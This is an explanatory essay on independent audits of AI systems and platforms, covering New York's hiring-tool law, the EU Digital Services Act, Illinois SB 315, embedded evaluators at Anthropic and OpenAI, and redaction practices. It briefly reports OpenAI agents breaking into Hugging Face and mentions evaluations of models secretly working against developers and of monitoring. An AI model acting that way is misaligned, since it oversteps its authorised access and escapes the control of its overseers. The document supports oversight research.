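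This invented statement takes less than a minute to read and reveals no trade secrets or user data. From it, a business customer can learn that the audit doesn't cover the product they use, and a user of the free app that contractors might still hold a copy of a deleted chat.

Some evaluators already publish part of this information. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It begins with the dates of the assessment and a statement about what the companies had redacted. The AI Evaluator Forum has also published a standard, AEF-1, for the conditions under which evaluators work.

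### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results online, but the law leaves companies to decide whether it applies to them.

The summary includes impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a low one and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

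For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 employers, and notices telling applicants about automated hiring tools from 13.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used an automated tool. Others may have used one that the law doesn't cover, since the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if its score is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or can be used to overrule a person's conclusion. An employer could decide that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and then post nothing. Outsiders can't tell whether that employer is right, because they can't see how its recruiters use the score.

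The 18 reports are therefore weak evidence of how many employers complied. The share of employers that posted a required audit could range from under 5%, if all 391 used a covered tool, to 100%, if only those 18 did.

The city's enforcement did not resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

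The low number of complaints is unsurprising, since an applicant who gets a rejection email can't see whether a tool scored them. The comptroller's review suggests that the law had limited effect because of weak enforcement as well as the narrow scope that the Center for Democracy and Technology criticised. A register of every employer that uses a hiring tool, including those that consider their tool exempt, would have given the city and researchers a list to check.

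### Europe's platforms and Illinois's AI developers

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes it harder for companies to avoid an audit by deciding that the law doesn't apply to them, because the European Commission designates the online platforms and search engines that fall under the Act's strictest rules. These are the services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

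The audit report must name the auditor, declare the auditor's interests and give the period covered, the methods and the main findings. It must also explain anything the auditor could not examine. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and any opinion other than "positive" comes with recommendations. The platform then has a month to explain in writing how it will carry them out, or why it won't.

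Platforms must publish the audit report and their response within three months of receiving the audit. The first reports came out in late 2024. Unlike a New York employer's table of impact ratios, they show which obligations a platform failed to meet. But many of the obligations are broad, such as reducing risks to public debate, so audit firms have to decide what counts as compliance, and two platforms with the same audit opinion may have met different standards.

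Platforms may remove confidential information and details that would help attackers from the public version of an audit report. They must send the complete version to the Commission and a national regulator, with reasons for each removal, so a regulator that can impose fines can check whether the removals were justified.

Illinois's SB 315 sets rules for publishing the annual audits described earlier. According to the Transparency Coalition, developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, update it every year and produce a transparency report before releasing a new or modified model.

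| Law | What the auditor checks | Does the audit cover data handling? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Bias in hiring tools by sex, race and ethnicity | No, although applicants can ask what data the tool collects and how long the employer keeps it |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Whether the largest platforms meet their duties under the Act | Partly, for example the ban on using sensitive personal data to target ads |
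| Illinois SB 315 | How developers of the most capable AI manage catastrophic risks | Only indirectly, for example through cybersecurity |

None of the three laws requires an auditor to test whether a chatbot company deletes chats when it promises to.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access comparable to what their own risk teams have. That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". The two companies have since set up different arrangements.

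Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR will publish its risk assessments and that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

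In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Amodei says Anthropic can still remove security-sensitive, legally privileged and proprietary information, but he rules out removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Amodei's rule protects the finding itself, but a company could still remove the supporting evidence as proprietary.

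OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. The table draws on the organisations' announcements and on the terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Six people will work there for four months. | Two reports |
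| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Staff will have six weeks of access from early December. | A report on released models only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with a test of its monitoring planned as well | Its findings, subject to OpenAI's rules on confidential information |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

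OpenAI can request redactions and ask evaluators to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its agreement in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about that model. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This resembles the European arrangement, except that in Europe the private report goes to a public regulator.

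Transluce also states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four seemed allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

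Access to employees matters because an engineer may mention a problem that isn't in any document. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI must either approve employees before they discuss anything of substance with the evaluators or join the conversation. Suppose an approved engineer says that a monitoring system was off for two weeks in October. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as a gap in the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but without independent proof it can't tell readers what the engineer said.

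Working inside a company can also make evaluators less willing to criticise it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, worries that evaluators who join the staff for Friday drinks will come to see them as friends. But he also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. Keeping placements short and rotating evaluators might reduce the risk of such friendships, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

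None of OpenAI's four assessments is about how long the company keeps users' chats or who reads them. Evaluators with access to source code, training data and staff would be well placed to look for a hidden store of prompts, if a company agreed to add that to their task.

### A private estimate and its public summary

A dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why it helps to have outsiders read the private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible.

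The public statement was defensible, because Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader could have taken the statement to mean a factor of 1.3. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic had set a threshold to give early warning of the risks from AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but disagreed about the threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether the redactions affected its conclusions. The public therefore learned about the disagreement even though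 it could not see all the evidence.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

The outside inquiry into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had much tighter limits. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions, and they couldn't query the main model involved. Apollo's six people will have about 500 working days between them over four months, compared with 18 for the breach inquiry.

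*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists further limits. OpenAI chose the investigators and restricted them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although staff had noticed related activity in late May. The investigators received a much more complete set of data only near the end of their visit. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research, wrote that the new data greatly changed their understanding of what had happened.

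The material included well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message board entries. The researchers would have needed to read about two entries a second to finish the message board in 18 eight-hour days. They relied instead on Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the activity under investigation. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that the researchers used about $400,000 in OpenAI credits and warned that relying on AI in this way could weaken the investigation.

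OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the researchers' report, but Redwood Research explains that OpenAI had agreed from the start to let them describe the scope and terms of their work. The researchers begin the report, which beSpacific reposted in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

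The report disclosed the limits of an inquiry that was far from thorough, so Jackson and Ford could criticise the dates and the late data. If OpenAI had announced only that independent experts had investigated the breach, readers might have assumed that the experts could examine whatever they wanted.

The public might also have seen no outside findings. Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach did not trigger California's reporting law, which covers a narrow set of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. OpenAI invited the researchers voluntarily, and a company that expects embarrassing results next time could choose not to invite any.

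### What secrecy protects

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence confidential. Anthropic argues that details of its safety work could help malicious actors, and that information about computing power and training is commercially sensitive.

Attackers can target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality to limit the damage from a leak. Only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, which they discuss by codename (METR, 2026).

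Other redactions have weaker reasons. While reviewing OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss models, METR recommended that the company give clearer criteria for its risk thresholds. To show how OpenAI had responded, METR compared an early draft of a paper with the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it treats drafts as confidential. METR (2025) reports that its conclusions did not change, but readers lost some of the evidence about whether OpenAI had followed the advice.

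Secrecy also makes it harder for other researchers to find an evaluator's mistakes. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the breach, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgments that outsiders can't inspect. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled methods for assessing. Methods for searching a database for a deleted chat are better understood, so readers of a data-handling audit lose less when they can't see the details of the search, though they still need to know which databases the auditor searched.

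An outsider can also review the redactions. METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6 and assessed how much the company had redacted and whether its stated reasons were sound. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, but METR has less to gain from hiding a problem than Anthropic does.

An audit's scope, dates, exclusions and funding rarely need to be secret, because they are of little use to an attacker or a competitor. An auditor can reasonably hold back the details of an unfixed security flaw until the company has had time to repair it. But if the auditor finds that the company is secretly keeping deleted chats, users will go on typing in personal information until they hear about it. The auditor can tell them promptly without revealing where the company stores the chats.
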